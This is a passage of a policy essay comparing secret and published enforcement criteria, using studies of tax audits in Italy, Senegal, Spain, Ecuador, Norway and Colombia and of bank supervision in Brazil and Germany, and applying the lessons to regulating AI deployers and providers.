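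That is 92 percent, compared with 47 percent for all partnership audits of the same tax year. The comparison is biased against the model, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. If every outstanding audit led to a correction, 33 of the 82 audits, or 40 percent, would end in one. An unchanged return also doesn't prove that the partnership obeyed the law, since auditors struggle to trace income through many layers of partners. The early results are therefore poor, but they don't show whether the model selected the wrong partnerships or selected the right ones and the auditors couldn't untangle them.

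The IRS ran the model only once, so 2,204 returns filed after February 2023 never received a score. A partnership could avoid being scored by filing late enough, even if it knew nothing about the model's criteria. TIGTA warned that large partnerships could use this gap to evade a layer of review, and the IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year.

A better score would have done little about the shortage of auditors. Between tax years 2011 and 2023, the audit rate for partnerships of this size fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent, while the number of returns more than doubled. The unit responsible then lost over a fifth of its staff in 2025. Across the agency, audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. Meanwhile, the number of AI tools has kept growing. In September,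 Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* on a review that found hundreds of AI uses, some of which the agency had not yet assessed for risk.

### Selective labels in Italy

When an agency trains a model on audits its staff chose, selective labels do more damage than a shortage of data. Suppose 10 percent of restaurants with a certain kind of return evade tax, but inspectors audit only the ones they have received tips about, and 60 percent of those evade. If the tips are not in the data, a model trained on the audits will predict that 60 percent of all such restaurants evade, and an agency that followed it would audit hundreds of honest ones.

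Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022), in *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, found a way to reduce the problem without random audits. The Italian tax agency has five years to audit a return, so it later audits some returns that it skipped at first. The tax year is already over and the return doesn't change in the meantime, so the later audit shows what an earlier one would have found.

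Their data cover 19 million returns by almost 4.8 million sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012, and 405,115 audits. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000), on 80 percent of the audited taxpayers from the first three years and tested it on the other 20 percent.

Dropping the tenth of the agency's audits that the model rated lowest would have lost only 3 percent of the evasion detected. Replacing them with the most promising returns among those audited later would have raised detected evasion by 38 percent and the amount taxpayers paid back by 29 percent. The replacements would have had to yield about four times as much as an average audit to make up the lost 3 percent and add 38 more.

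Battaglini and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate, in which replacing the bottom tenth of audits with average ones raises detected evasion by 6.7 percent. This estimate is safer because it relies only on the model's ability to recognise bad past audits, not to find good new cases. The larger estimate assumes that returns the agency audited later resemble those it never audited. Battaglini and colleagues argue that inspectors would not deliberately postpone a promising case, and they show that late audits yield about as much as others. That supports the comparison among audited returns, but it is weaker evidence about the great majority of returns, which were never audited.

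Neither estimate accounts for taxpayers adapting to the model. They filed their returns before it existed, so they had no reason to try to avoid being selected by it. Italian accountants already tell their clients about other clients' audits, and if the agency adopted the model, they would soon start to see which returns it selected. The 38 percent is therefore best read as the gain in the first year.

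### Inspectors against a formula in Senegal

A field experiment in Senegal, reported in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), gives a less favourable result. The researchers worked with the national tax administration, whose inspectors had until then picked all cases themselves. For full audits at a firm's premises, inspectors chose half the cases and a risk score determined the other half. For audits done from the office, inspectors and the risk score each supplied 45 percent of the cases, and the remaining 10 percent were drawn at random.

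The score was based on whether a firm's declarations conflicted with records from customs, public procurement or trading partners, and whether its figures were out of line with those of similar firms. The researchers used an explicit formula instead of machine learning, partly because Senegal had few records of past audits and partly so that inspectors could understand it.

Inspectors were 4 percentage points less likely to start an audit selected by the score than one they had chosen themselves, and the score-selected audits they did start were 5 points less likely to uncover evasion. The payments they demanded were about the same share of a firm's turnover under both methods. According to the paper's abstract, the inspectors' cases produced more money in total because inspectors chose larger firms, but according to its introduction, the payments were statistically equivalent in absolute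 terms as well.

Inspectors could put less effort into cases a computer had selected, and their reluctance to start those cases suggests that some did, so this result does not prove that they judge better than software. Among firms with outside records, roughly 28 percent of taxpayers, audits selected by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those selected by inspectors. Among the rest they were less likely to, presumably because the formula had only a firm's own declarations and little to check them against, while an inspector may know the business.

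The Italian study used rich data to estimate what would happen if an agency replaced the worst tenth of its audit choices. In Senegal, a simple formula actually replaced about half of the choices, including good ones, and people then had to act on the results.

### When firms know what triggers a check

In Spain, firms respond to a known revenue threshold. The tax agency has a special unit for companies with more than 6 million euros in annual revenue, which monitors them more closely than the ordinary offices monitor smaller ones. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, estimated how many companies would report each level of revenue without the threshold, by fitting a smooth curve to the number of companies at revenue levels further from it. More companies than the curve predicted reported revenue just below 6 million euros, and fewer reported revenue just above, a pattern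 called *bunching*.

A company can stay below the line by selling less or by hiding sales. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez argue that most of the response is misreporting. Bunching below the line was also stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. The special unit's extra attention is a greater risk to evaders in those industries because the unit has more records to check.

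These companies knew the threshold, just as Italian businesses knew the minimum incomes in the Sector Studies, and they wanted to avoid the close monitoring above it. The study therefore measures how much firms dislike such monitoring and how they act on that dislike when the trigger is public. It does not measure how quickly they would have found a hidden trigger.

In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied a natural experiment in which Ecuador's tax agency notified firms that they had reported less revenue on past returns than other parties' records implied. Firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, matching the agency's figure when the notice gave one. But they also reported 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue. At a tax rate of 25 percent, a firm that added $100 of revenue would therefore owe $1 more instead of $25.

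Some of the added costs may have been real, since a firm that hides a sale may also hide what it spent on it. But the added costs almost exactly cancelled the revenue correction, which suggests that firms chose the amounts to offset it. Bachas and colleagues cite this study among others as evidence that taxpayers move their evasion to items that are harder to verify. A regulator that counted only corrected revenue would have greatly overestimated the notices' success.

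Of these cases, the Ecuadorian one comes closest to firms learning what a screen looks for, because the firms found out which line of the tax return the agency could check and changed another. But the agency told them, so they did not have to deduce it from a pattern of audits.

The IRS sent similar letters in October 2023 to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets had discrepancies. TIGTA reports that 163 did not answer and that the IRS rejected the answers of another 182. None of the letters led to an audit, because the IRS lacked the staff and was running out of time under the statute of limitations. The recipients learned nothing about a selection formula from this, but those who ignored the letter learned that they could do so without triggering an audit.

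### Does an audit make people more honest?

Studies from Norway and Finland are more encouraging. In *Compliance Effects of Risk-Based Tax Audits*, Løyland, Raaum and co-authors (2019) studied Norwegian wage earners. The tax administration had used machine learning to score them for risk and audited those above a cut-off. People just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly identical apart from the audit, so comparing their later returns gives a fair estimate of its effect. The audits improved compliance in later years. The researchers also used data from random audits to estimate the effect at other scores, and concluded that a far lower cut-off would have raised the most revenue net of costs.

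Finnish research by Jarkko Harju and co-authors also found that firms' reporting improved after risk-based audits. Such evidence calls for more caution when it rests on comparing audited firms with similar unaudited ones. A screen picks firms whose latest return looks odd, and their next return may be more ordinary even without an audit. The Norwegian comparison largely avoids this problem because people on both sides of the cut-off had almost equally suspicious returns.

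The Norwegian method also helps to separate fear of an audit from knowledge of the selection criteria. It works only if people cannot do what Spanish companies do and place themselves just under the cut-off. The improvement must therefore come from something else, such as fear of a second audit or a better understanding of which claims the law allows, both of which a regulator wants.

The result could still miss one kind of learning. An audit shows people which claim attracted attention, and some may drop that claim and inflate another, as the Ecuadorian firms did with their costs. Total tax reported is therefore a better measure than the item under audit, although it too will miss income that people have stopped declaring. The most direct test would be a second audit of the same people that covered the whole return, not just the lines a screen flagged.

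None of these studies found taxpayers working out a secret score. In Spain and Ecuador, where firms clearly gamed enforcement, the authorities had told them what to avoid or correct. This may mean that secrecy works, or only that taxpayers who evade a secret screen leave little evidence for researchers to find. The IRS could test this more easily than outsiders by checking whether low-scoring returns in its random audits contain more evasion the longer a version of the formula has been in use.

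## Should audit criteria be secret or published?

Most tax agencies keep their audit selection criteria secret, as the IRS does with its scores. For two decades, Italy instead disclosed its criteria to businesses with revenue of up to about 5.2 million euros. Under the Sector Studies, which began in 1998, the tax agency gave these firms software that estimated how much revenue a business like theirs should have taken in. A firm that declared at least this *presumed revenue* was exempt from one class of audit.

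Publishing such a line may lead firms that had planned to declare less to raise their figure to reach it, but it may also lead firms that earned more to lower theirs, because they now know how much is enough.

### How the Sector Studies worked

A publicly owned company, SOSE, used past declarations to fit a separate linear model of revenue for each type of business. The inputs included costs, staff, equipment, and the size and location of the premises. Between February and May each year, the tax agency released a free program called Gerico. A firm entered its figures, and Gerico multiplied them by the model's coefficients and displayed the presumed revenue. The firm had until June or September to file, so it had time to reconsider the revenue it would declare. If it declared less than the presumed amount, the agency had legal grounds to open an assessment. The agency could still audit a firm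 that declared at least that much, but only for reasons unrelated to the Sector Studies.

In *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024) analysed 26.6 million of these files from 2007 to 2016. Declared revenues bunched at the line. In the first percentage point above it, the excess of files was 9.6 times the number a smooth curve would predict. Firms can hardly have got there by adjusting their real sales, because Gerico was released only after the business year had ended.

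The bunching was heavier in provinces with more evasion of other taxes. It was also heavier among the self-employed, who keep simpler books than corporations, and in trades that sell to final consumers, where no business customer reports the purchase. So many firms at the line were probably evading tax. But the bunching alone does not show whether publication increased or reduced their evasion, since a firm could have moved to the line from either side.

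### A model of the published line

Di Gregorio and colleagues compare publication with secrecy by contrasting a published line with a flat rule, under which every firm expects the same chance of an audit whatever it declares. The flat rule represents secrecy because a firm that does not know where the line is cannot respond to it.

Suppose a firm declares less than its true income and hides the amount e. It saves tax at rate τ on that amount. With probability p the agency audits it, finds everything, and collects γ times the evaded tax. Hiding income also has a cost c(e), such as the trouble of keeping a second set of books. The firm's expected gain is

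τe(1 − pγ) − c(e),

where p is high if the firm declares less than the line and low if it declares the line or more.

Suppose the tax rate is 0.3, the penalty factor is 2, and hiding e units of income costs a firm e²/200. The audit probability is 0.2 for declarations below the line and 0 for those at or above it. Below the line, a firm gains an expected 0.3 × (1 − 0.2 × 2) = 0.18 from each further unit it hides, at a marginal cost of e/100, so it stops at 18 units. Above the line, it gains the full 0.3 per unit, so it hides up to 30 units, as long as its declaration doesn't fall below the line.

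Now consider a firm whose true income is 10 over the line. If it hid 18, it would declare an income below the line, and its expected gain would be 1.62. If it hides only 10, it declares exactly the line, runs no risk of an audit, and gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Publication therefore leads it to hide 10 instead of 18. A firm whose income is 50 over the line can hide 30 and still declare 20 over the line, so publication leads it to hide 30 instead of 18.

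A firm with income 6 over the line is indifferent between hiding 6 and hiding 18, because safely hiding 6 also brings 1.62. All firms between 6 and 30 over the line declare exactly the line, forming the cluster in the data. Firms with incomes below this range still hide 18, as long as they have that much to hide.

With this cost function, and if every firm has enough income to hide, the published line always beats a flat rule that uses the same number of audits, even when many firms are prosperous. A flat rule with a probability of 0.2 would need more audits, because it would also cover firms above the line. Suppose half of all firms declare less than the line. If the agency spread the same number of audits evenly, each firm would face a probability of 0.1 and hide 24. Under the published line, half the firms hide 18, which is 6 less, and the others hide at most 30, which is 6 more. The firms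 in the cluster hide less than 30, so the total amount hidden is lower than under the flat rule.

Di Gregorio and colleagues also derive a condition for other cost functions. Starting from a flat rule, a small cut in audits above the line, with no change below it, raises total declared income if

e > (1 − F)/f.

Here e is the amount each firm hides under the flat rule, f is the density of firms whose true income is exactly e above the line, and 1 − F is the share of firms with more income than that. If e is 18 and 1 percent of firms fall in each unit of income around that point, the condition holds as long as fewer than 18 percent of firms earn more. Publication therefore raises revenue when many firms are within reach of the line and few are far above it. An agency could always meet the condition by setting the line high enough, but it would then gain revenue from only a few firms.

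The flat rule is a weak baseline in one respect. With a real secret screen, an agency can send auditors to the most suspicious returns, and the model ignores the money those audits recover. Di Gregorio and colleagues justify this omission by noting that agencies audit few small businesses and recover little from them. It would be harder to defend for large companies.

### The reform of 2011

From 2011, Italy widened the gap in treatment between firms above and below the line. Firms that declared enough, and whose accounts also passed several plausibility checks, became exempt from more kinds of audit, and the agency had one year less to reopen their returns. The government also encouraged the agency to pursue the other firms harder. The change reached sectors in different years, so Di Gregorio and colleagues could compare 155 sectors before and after they joined with sectors that had not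 yet joined.

Firms that had been below the line declared more relative to their presumed revenue, and those that had been above it declared less, as the model predicts. Overall, the tax base grew. Reported profits averaged 16.2 percent higher over the six years after a sector joined, a cumulative 33,672 euros for the average business.

Reported costs also rose, by 20.7 percent in the sixth year, but they did not cancel the extra revenue as they had in Ecuador. An earlier version of the paper, by Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), suggests a reason. Higher reported costs also raised a firm's presumed revenue, so a firm that invented expenses raised its own threshold.

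There are reasons for caution about the 16.2 percent figure. Revenue, costs and profits all rose by roughly similar percentages, which would also happen if the sectors that joined early simply had better years, and the agency chose the order in which sectors joined. Trends before the reform were fairly stable, which is reassuring, but the sample includes only firms that filed every year for a decade, and these tend to be larger and more compliant than average.

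The line was also public before the reform, so a conclusion about secrecy needs an extra step. In the model, each widening of the gap in audit risk adds less declared income than the one before, so if widening an existing gap still helped, the existing gap must have been better than none. This holds only under certain conditions, for example that audits are rare and the extra scrutiny below the line is not too large compared with the relief above it. Di Gregorio and Paradisi made a more direct comparison by simulating firms that did not know their lines, and estimated that publication raised declared revenue by 6.3 to 7.7 percent. The two results rest on different assumptions and both indicate that publication helped, but neither comes from observing Italian firms under a secret rule.

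*Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, by Paradisi and Sartori (2024), gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. When taxpayers know that a predictive model guides audits, the tax agency does best by using the model mostly to encourage them to declare more income, and the audits themselves bring in very little revenue. How much the agency gains depends on how precisely the model predicts income.

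### Moving the line

In the theory, a firm cannot change its own line, but Italian firms could, because Gerico computed presumed revenue from figures they supplied. *Taxpayers' Choices Under Studi di Settore* (Santoro, 2008) gives the example of property firms, whose presumed revenue rose by about 7 euros for each square metre of rented building. A firm with 1,000 square metres that reported only 800 would lower its line from 7,040 to 5,632 euros. A restaurant could lower its line by reporting fewer tables than it had.

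Understating a cost, such as wages, is less attractive because the firm gives up a tax deduction. Floor space and tables carry no deduction, so a firm loses nothing by leaving them out unless someone counts them. Until 2004 the agency concentrated on firms whose revenue was below the line and hardly ever checked the inputs that determined that line.

The share of firms below their line, and so open to this kind of audit, fell from 51 percent in 1998 to 31 percent in 2004. But among the 1.5 million firms that the system had covered from the start, average presumed revenue hardly moved, from 125,529 euros in 1998 to 127,715 in 2001. Santoro cites an analysis that ruled out the business cycle as an explanation, and reports that many tax advisers admitted to having "played with Gerico". Part of the drop in the share of firms below their line therefore came from firms lowering the line itself.

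Santoro also simulated an agency getting tougher on revenue shortfalls without checking inputs. In one comparison, the simulated property firm came to expect its chance of an audit to rise more steeply as its shortfall grew. If false floor space was hard to conceal, the firm's declared revenue rose from 3,866 to 5,270 euros. If it was easy to conceal, declared revenue fell from 3,179 to 1,974 euros, because the firm understated its floor space even more. Stricter enforcement of a published threshold can therefore backfire when the firm can lower that threshold by misreporting its inputs.

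Italy began to close this gap with its 2007 budget law, which introduced a specific penalty for false inputs. The agency announced a campaign to check inputs and added indicators meant to detect, for instance, altered values for stock and equipment. The 2011 reform, which had encouraging results, came after these changes and also required firms to pass plausibility checks. Those checks may partly explain why publication worked better in the second decade than in the first, although no study has separated their effect.

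Ferrara, Campagna and colleagues (2021), writing from SOSE itself, are less enthusiastic about published formulas in *Presumptive taxation and firms' efficiency*. They cite a survey finding that such systems usually do little to raise revenue or compliance, and object that a threshold based on the average firm lets better firms hide whatever they earn above it. They propose comparing each firm with the most efficient ones in its sector, replacing suspiciously low inputs with estimates, and telling firms their efficiency scores only after they file. The delay would prevent a firm from adjusting that year's return in response to its score, though it could still use the score to prepare the next one.

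### What replaced the Sector Studies

Since tax year 2018, Italy has scored small businesses from 1 to 10 on synthetic indices of fiscal reliability, or ISA. The score is a simple average of several indicators, according to *Gli indici sintetici di affidabilità fiscale* (2025), a guide from the tax agency, Agenzia delle Entrate. Some indicators measure whether a firm's figures are plausible in relation to one another, and others apply only if something is wrong, such as a mismatch with an outside database. A score of 8 takes a year off the period in which the agency can reassess the firm, and a score of 8.5 exempts the firm from certain audits based on presumptions.

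Firms can still read the full method, including the coefficients, and use free software to see their score before they file. A firm that wants a higher score may declare income that does not appear in its books, and it faces no penalty for this if it pays the tax on time. For tax year 2024, 46.7 percent of the 2.7 million firms covered scored at least 8, according to Direzione Studi e Ricerche Economico-Fiscali's *Gli Indici Sintetici di Affidabilità Fiscale*.

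Firms now control fewer of the inputs, because the agency supplies some of the variables from their filings over the previous eight years (Agenzia delle Entrate, *Nota tecnica e metodologica*). False data can bring a fine of only 250 to 2,000 euros, which is small compared with what a profitable firm might save by avoiding an audit. The agency issued the rules for the rewards again in April 2026 (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026), so Italy has evidently not concluded that publication was the mistake.

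### Colombia's poverty score

Publishing the criteria went much worse in Colombia, where a score determined who received welfare. From 1994, municipalities interviewed poor households about their housing, utilities, education, work and income. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, but municipal staff conducted the interviews and entered the data.

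Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. From 1998, far more people scored just under the eligibility line than just over it, and the gap grew until 2003. Separate household surveys, where nobody stood to gain from a low score, showed no such gap.

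Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and found that most of them matched, so whoever manipulated the scores had mostly done it by changing the answers. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97 percent of them scored below the eligibility line. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

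Officials probably did the cheating more often than families. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were closer, and it appears to have been smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations, which made cheating riskier.

The pamphlet may not be the only cause of the manipulation. Municipalities already had the scoring program and could have used trial and error to find answers that produced a low score. Over the same years, residents were learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, so politicians had more to gain from providing low scores. Some mayors were already seeking votes before 1998 by scheduling extra interviews ahead of elections, and disclosure seems to have changed how politicians did this.

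The main difference from Italy is that Italian firms owed more tax when they raised their declared revenue to reach the threshold, which was the purpose of the rule. A Colombian official could change an answer at no cost, and the family gained insurance. The officials who knew the formula also controlled the data, with little outside checking. Italy's early trouble with floor space and tables had the same cause on a smaller scale.

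### When secrecy deters more

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, a 2006 paper by the economist Edward Lazear, addresses this choice in general terms. In Di Gregorio and Paradisi's summary, authorities do better to disclose what they will enforce when they have few resources and misbehaviour costs little. Disclosure then concentrates the incentive to comply where it can have an effect.

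Suppose a road has 100 stretches, speeding on each one is worth 3 euros to a driver, and the fine is 20 euros. If police secretly patrol 10 stretches, the expected fine is 2 euros per stretch, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce the locations, drivers slow down on those 10. With 20 secret patrols, the expected fine rises to 4 euros per stretch, so drivers slow down on all 100, while an announcement would slow them on only 20. Doubling the fine would make secrecy the better choice even with 10 patrols.

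This suggests different policies for different parts of the AI industry. A regulator with thousands of small deployers and a handful of examiners is like the police with 10 patrols, and may achieve more by naming the few requirements it will check. Deployers may then neglect all the others, just as a teacher may drop whatever is not on the test. With a large provider that faces frequent audits and heavy fines, the regulator may do better by not telling it which requirements will be checked.

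### The case from fairness

Publication can also be defended on grounds of due process, whatever its effect on revenue. People should be able to know a rule before the state penalises them for breaking it, and to contest a decision they believe is wrong. A firm that doesn't know why it scored badly can't do either.

This argument is strong for the legal standard itself and weaker for the choice of whom to audit, because an audit is a burden but not a finding of guilt, and the firm can defend itself once the audit begins. The distinction no longer holds when a score does more than select firms for audit. In *Da affidabilità a presunzione*, the Italian trade publication Sistema Ratio complains that the tax agency increasingly uses low ISA scores as a basis for estimating what a firm owes, which turns a tool for selecting cases into a presumption of evasion. The same concern applies when a high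 score earns legal protection, such as the presumption of compliance that O'Keefe and Frazier propose for users of approved tools, because competitors and the public have an interest in knowing how the firm earned that score.

Honest firms can have low scores. Santoro mentions owners who fall ill and businesses that stop production for a while, and Ferrara and colleagues point out that presumed revenue cannot distinguish evasion from poor management. A published formula lets such a firm see the problem and prepare its explanation. But it may also push the firm to declare income it never earned to avoid trouble, although Di Gregorio and Paradisi cite evidence that over-reporting is rare in Italy.

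Outsiders can also check a public formula for bias between groups. According to Santoro, a commission that reviewed the Sector Studies for the Italian government reported that an arbitrary step in the calculations may have favoured some industries over others. Industry associations had sat on the committee that reviewed each formula, so openness to the industry did not prevent the problem and may have contributed to it.

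Secret criteria also rarely stay secret from every firm, as the KPMG case shows. When some firms already know the criteria, publishing them removes those firms' advantage over the others.

### Which AI standards are safe to publish

The Italian and Colombian cases suggest that a regulator can safely publish a criterion if the cheapest way to meet it is to behave as the regulator intends, and if someone other than the audited firm can verify the inputs. Publishing is also safer when few firms already far exceed the requirement, because those firms could do less and still pass.

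Documentation standards do badly on the first two conditions. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that follows officially recognised technical standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. If a standard requires a risk assessment or a monitoring plan, the easiest way to satisfy it is to have a language model write one. The authorities must still publish such standards, because providers can't follow secret ones. But a regulator that decided which firms to leave alone by checking whether they had the right documents would repeat Italy's early mistake of trusting the firm's own inputs.

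The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so carries extra duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Like Spain's 6-million-euro threshold, this one gives firms a reason to stay below it. A developer can do so by training a smaller model, which may reduce the risk, or by getting the same capability with less recorded computation, which does not. Suppliers of computing power keep their own records, so the amount used is at least partly verifiable. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and may become a worse one as training methods improve.

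For the bank's lending agents in the earlier example, a limit on differences in refusal rates could come closer to the Italian line at its best. Suppose the regulator announces that it will audit any bank whose agents' refusal rates for two ethnic groups differ by more than 2 percentage points in paired applications. A bank with a 5-point gap then has a reason to correct its agents, but a bank with no gap could let one grow to 2 points without being audited. The regulator should therefore set the limit no higher than the largest gap it can accept.

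All of this depends on keeping the invented applications secret. If the bank or its provider had them, it could adjust the agents' answers for only those applications, much as Colombian officials entered whatever answers produced a passing score. The regulator can publish the method and the limit, and write new applications for each test.

The Italian idea could easily fail if a regulator applied it to incident reports. The regulator might estimate how many errors a deployment of a given type and size should have, publish the estimate, and audit deployers that report fewer. The estimate would work like presumed revenue and discourage firms from hiding errors. But an Italian firm paid tax on every extra euro it declared, whereas a deployer could reach the expected number by reporting trivial errors and leaving out serious ones. Publishing the estimate would work only if someone checked which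 errors deployers reported, or if the regulator could make its own count from customer complaints.

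## Does supervisory technology change what banks do or only what they report?

Banks report to their supervisors more often than most firms file tax returns. In Brazil, for example, they submit balance sheets every month or every quarter. Software can therefore compare a bank's figures with earlier ones many times a year, but each report also gives the bank a chance to learn which figures prompt a call from the supervisor.

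When supervisors flag a bank, it can lend more carefully or merely report differently. In Brazil, flagged banks admitted to more bad loans and also lent less to weak borrowers, though the effect wore off within about a year and a half. In Germany, banks whose capital requirements depended on their own risk estimates reported estimates that were too low, even though supervisors had to approve the models behind them.

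### From trial to daily use

Supervisors have run software on banks' accounts since the 1990s, at first mainly to calculate financial ratios between inspections. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, describe how the tools have developed since then. Some check a bank's reports for inconsistencies, such as branch deposits that don't add up to the parent bank's total. Others are used to predict distress. The US Federal Reserve's tool does this by analysing hundreds of variables from financial statements, including overdue loans and capital ratios. The central banks of Italy and Thailand have built tools that read the minutes of board meetings. Other authorities use software to watch trades, or to search reports of suspicious payments for groups of people and companies that may be acting together.

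Most authorities that experiment with supervisory technology now use at least one tool. In a 2023 survey, 44 of 50 authorities had put one into use, according to *Peering through the hype* (Prenio, 2024), a review for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In a second survey, of 32 authorities in early 2024, 72 percent had a tool they considered successfully deployed, and 53 percent had one that had become indispensable to part of their supervision. The respondents belong to a network of especially active authorities, so the figures for all supervisors are probably lower. *Making Suptech Work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025), another BIS paper, counts 171 authorities with live tools by 2024 but reports that few have fully integrated them into daily work.

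The tools that lasted mostly speed up work supervisors already did. One finds loans that small banks have put in the wrong risk class and can examine a whole portfolio faster than staff could check a sample. A tool for reading board minutes did worse. Its developers had only two and a half years of minutes from a few institutions, in different formats, and supervisors had to ask a separate data unit to run it. Tools that monitor social media lost some of their data when platforms stopped allowing automated collection.

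These surveys contain little evidence about banks' behaviour. Almost all authorities that assess whether a tool has succeeded look at how much their staff use it, and Prenio found that only a small minority count the problems it identifies. A tool that staff use often could therefore be judged a success without changing anything at a bank.

### What happened after a flag in Brazil

The Central Bank of Brazil has used an early-warning system since the end of 2010. The software checks whether each institution's figures are consistent with one another and compares them with its past figures and those of similar institutions. It may raise an alert if, for example, a bank's capital falls quickly, even if the bank still has more than the legal minimum. Analysts describe the concern to a supervisory unit, which may do anything from sending an email to visiting the bank. The central bank does not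 announce these actions, and they carry no penalty or explicit demand for more capital. Institutions resolve half of the cases within 25 days.

Degryse and colleagues studied 1,285 banks and other institutions that lend to companies. Between 2010 and 2022, the system led to supervisory action at 204 of them. The researchers compared how each institution's accounts changed in the 24 months after its first flag with the change at institutions that were never flagged or had not yet been flagged. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between banks and shocks that affect all banks at once.

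After a bank was flagged, the bad loans it reported rose by 0.8 percent of its total assets, an increase of roughly a fifth over the sample average of about 4 percent. Provisions, the money a bank sets aside for expected losses, also rose by about a fifth. Capital and total lending did not change measurably.

More reported bad loans could mean that a bank revealed old problems or ran into new ones. New problems are a serious possibility because the software looks for banks heading for trouble. But before the flags, bad loans at these banks had moved in line with those at other banks. Flagged banks also marked down their riskiest borrowers, bringing their ratings closer to those that other banks gave the same companies. This is stronger evidence that the flagged banks were revealing old problems, because if the borrowers had deteriorated, the other banks should have marked them down too.

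The banks' lending changed as well. Degryse and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same quarter from flagged and unflagged banks, so a change in the company's need for credit cannot explain the result. Flagged banks reduced credit by 3 to 5 percent to borrowers who were behind on their payments, relative to other borrowers. They also charged these borrowers about a tenth more interest (33 percent instead of 30, for example) and shortened their loans by around 15 percent. Few of the flags concerned loans, and the results hold when those are excluded.

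The changes in reporting and lending may be connected. A bank that wants to hide a bad loan can lend the borrower more money so the borrower can keep up the payments, a practice called *evergreening*. Once the bank has admitted the loss, it has less reason to do this.

The effects were modest compared with those of inspections, in which supervisors go through a bank's loans in detail. Degryse and colleagues cite two studies in which inspected banks cut credit to unproductive borrowers by 20 and 60 percent. The effects of a flag also faded and were no longer statistically detectable after 15 to 18 months.

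It is unclear how much of the effect came from the software. The study measures what happened when an alert led to contact with a supervisor, but it has no comparison group of banks that supervisors chose to contact without the software's help. The team's experience mattered, since reported bad loans did not rise when a less experienced team handled the case.

### What a bank learns from a flag

Degryse and colleagues attribute the results to *moral suasion*. They argue that contact with the supervisor teaches a bank what the supervisor expects, knows and "can reasonably find out", so the bank becomes more cautious. The other usual explanations fit poorly. Investors never heard about the flags, so they could not have punished the banks for them, and banks with little capital did not respond more strongly than others.

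Some of the evidence for this account is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect was larger for banks in cities without a central bank office, perhaps because those banks assumed that distance protected them. But the estimate for banks close to an office is so imprecise that their response could have been just as large. Unflagged banks in the same municipality as a flagged one reported 12 percent more bad loans, perhaps because the news spread, as it did among clients of the same accountant in Italy. A local recession could also explain the increase, since it would raise bad loans at all the banks in a town and the comparison removes only nationwide shocks.

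A bank could also use the same lessons to work out what to hide. In a shorter summary of the study, Degryse and colleagues write that the technology improves banks' understanding of the regulator's "monitoring capabilities". A bank that knows those capabilities also has a better idea of their limits.

One result fits this worry. About 60 percent of the flags concerned a failure to comply with regulations, and the rest concerned inconsistent reports. Reported bad loans rose by 1 percent of assets after a flag for non-compliance, but by only 0.2 percent after a flag for inconsistency, an increase statistically indistinguishable from zero. Degryse and colleagues take this difference as support for moral suasion, arguing that a flag for non-compliance reveals more about the supervisor's views. But a bank told that two of its figures are inconsistent can also make them match without becoming more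 candid about its loans. The estimates are imprecise, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

The best test would be how banks respond to a second flag. If they had learned what to hide, they should reveal less the second time. Thirty institutions in the sample had more than one flag, but the researchers used only the first, to keep the periods before and after it from overlapping. The fading of the effect is also inconclusive, since it could reflect new concealment, a return to old habits, or the end of the supervisor's attention.

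Brazil's central bank collects data on almost every company loan above a low threshold, and the typical borrower in the study had two lenders. This limited what a bank could hide, because if it rated a struggling company too generously, the company's other bank could report a lower rating.

### When a bank's own model sets its capital

A Brazilian bank that had been flagged had no fine to avoid by misreporting. Large German banks had a direct financial reason to report low risk, because their own risk estimates determined how much of their lending they had to fund with shareholders' money, or *capital*, instead of debt. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything.

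Under the older international rules, Basel I, a bank generally needed capital equal to 8 percent of an unsecured loan to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's *probability of default* within a year. A standard formula converts this estimate into a capital requirement. For an unsecured loan of 10 million euros to a company, a bank needs about 519,000 euros of capital if it estimates the probability of default at 0.38 percent, and about 585,000 euros if it estimates 0.49 percent.

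*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares such estimates with what happened to the borrowers. It uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 had adopted the model-based approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans.

The models predicted too few defaults in every one of the five years. The average estimate was 1.8 percent, while actual default rates ranged from 2.1 to 3.0 percent. The gap was proportionally widest for the loans the banks rated safest. In the safest quarter, the banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital, 76 percent more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these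 loans.

A model can be wrong without anyone gaming it, especially during a financial crisis. To distinguish honest errors from gaming, Behn and colleagues used the reform's phased introduction. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not for others. Banks reported estimates for both kinds.

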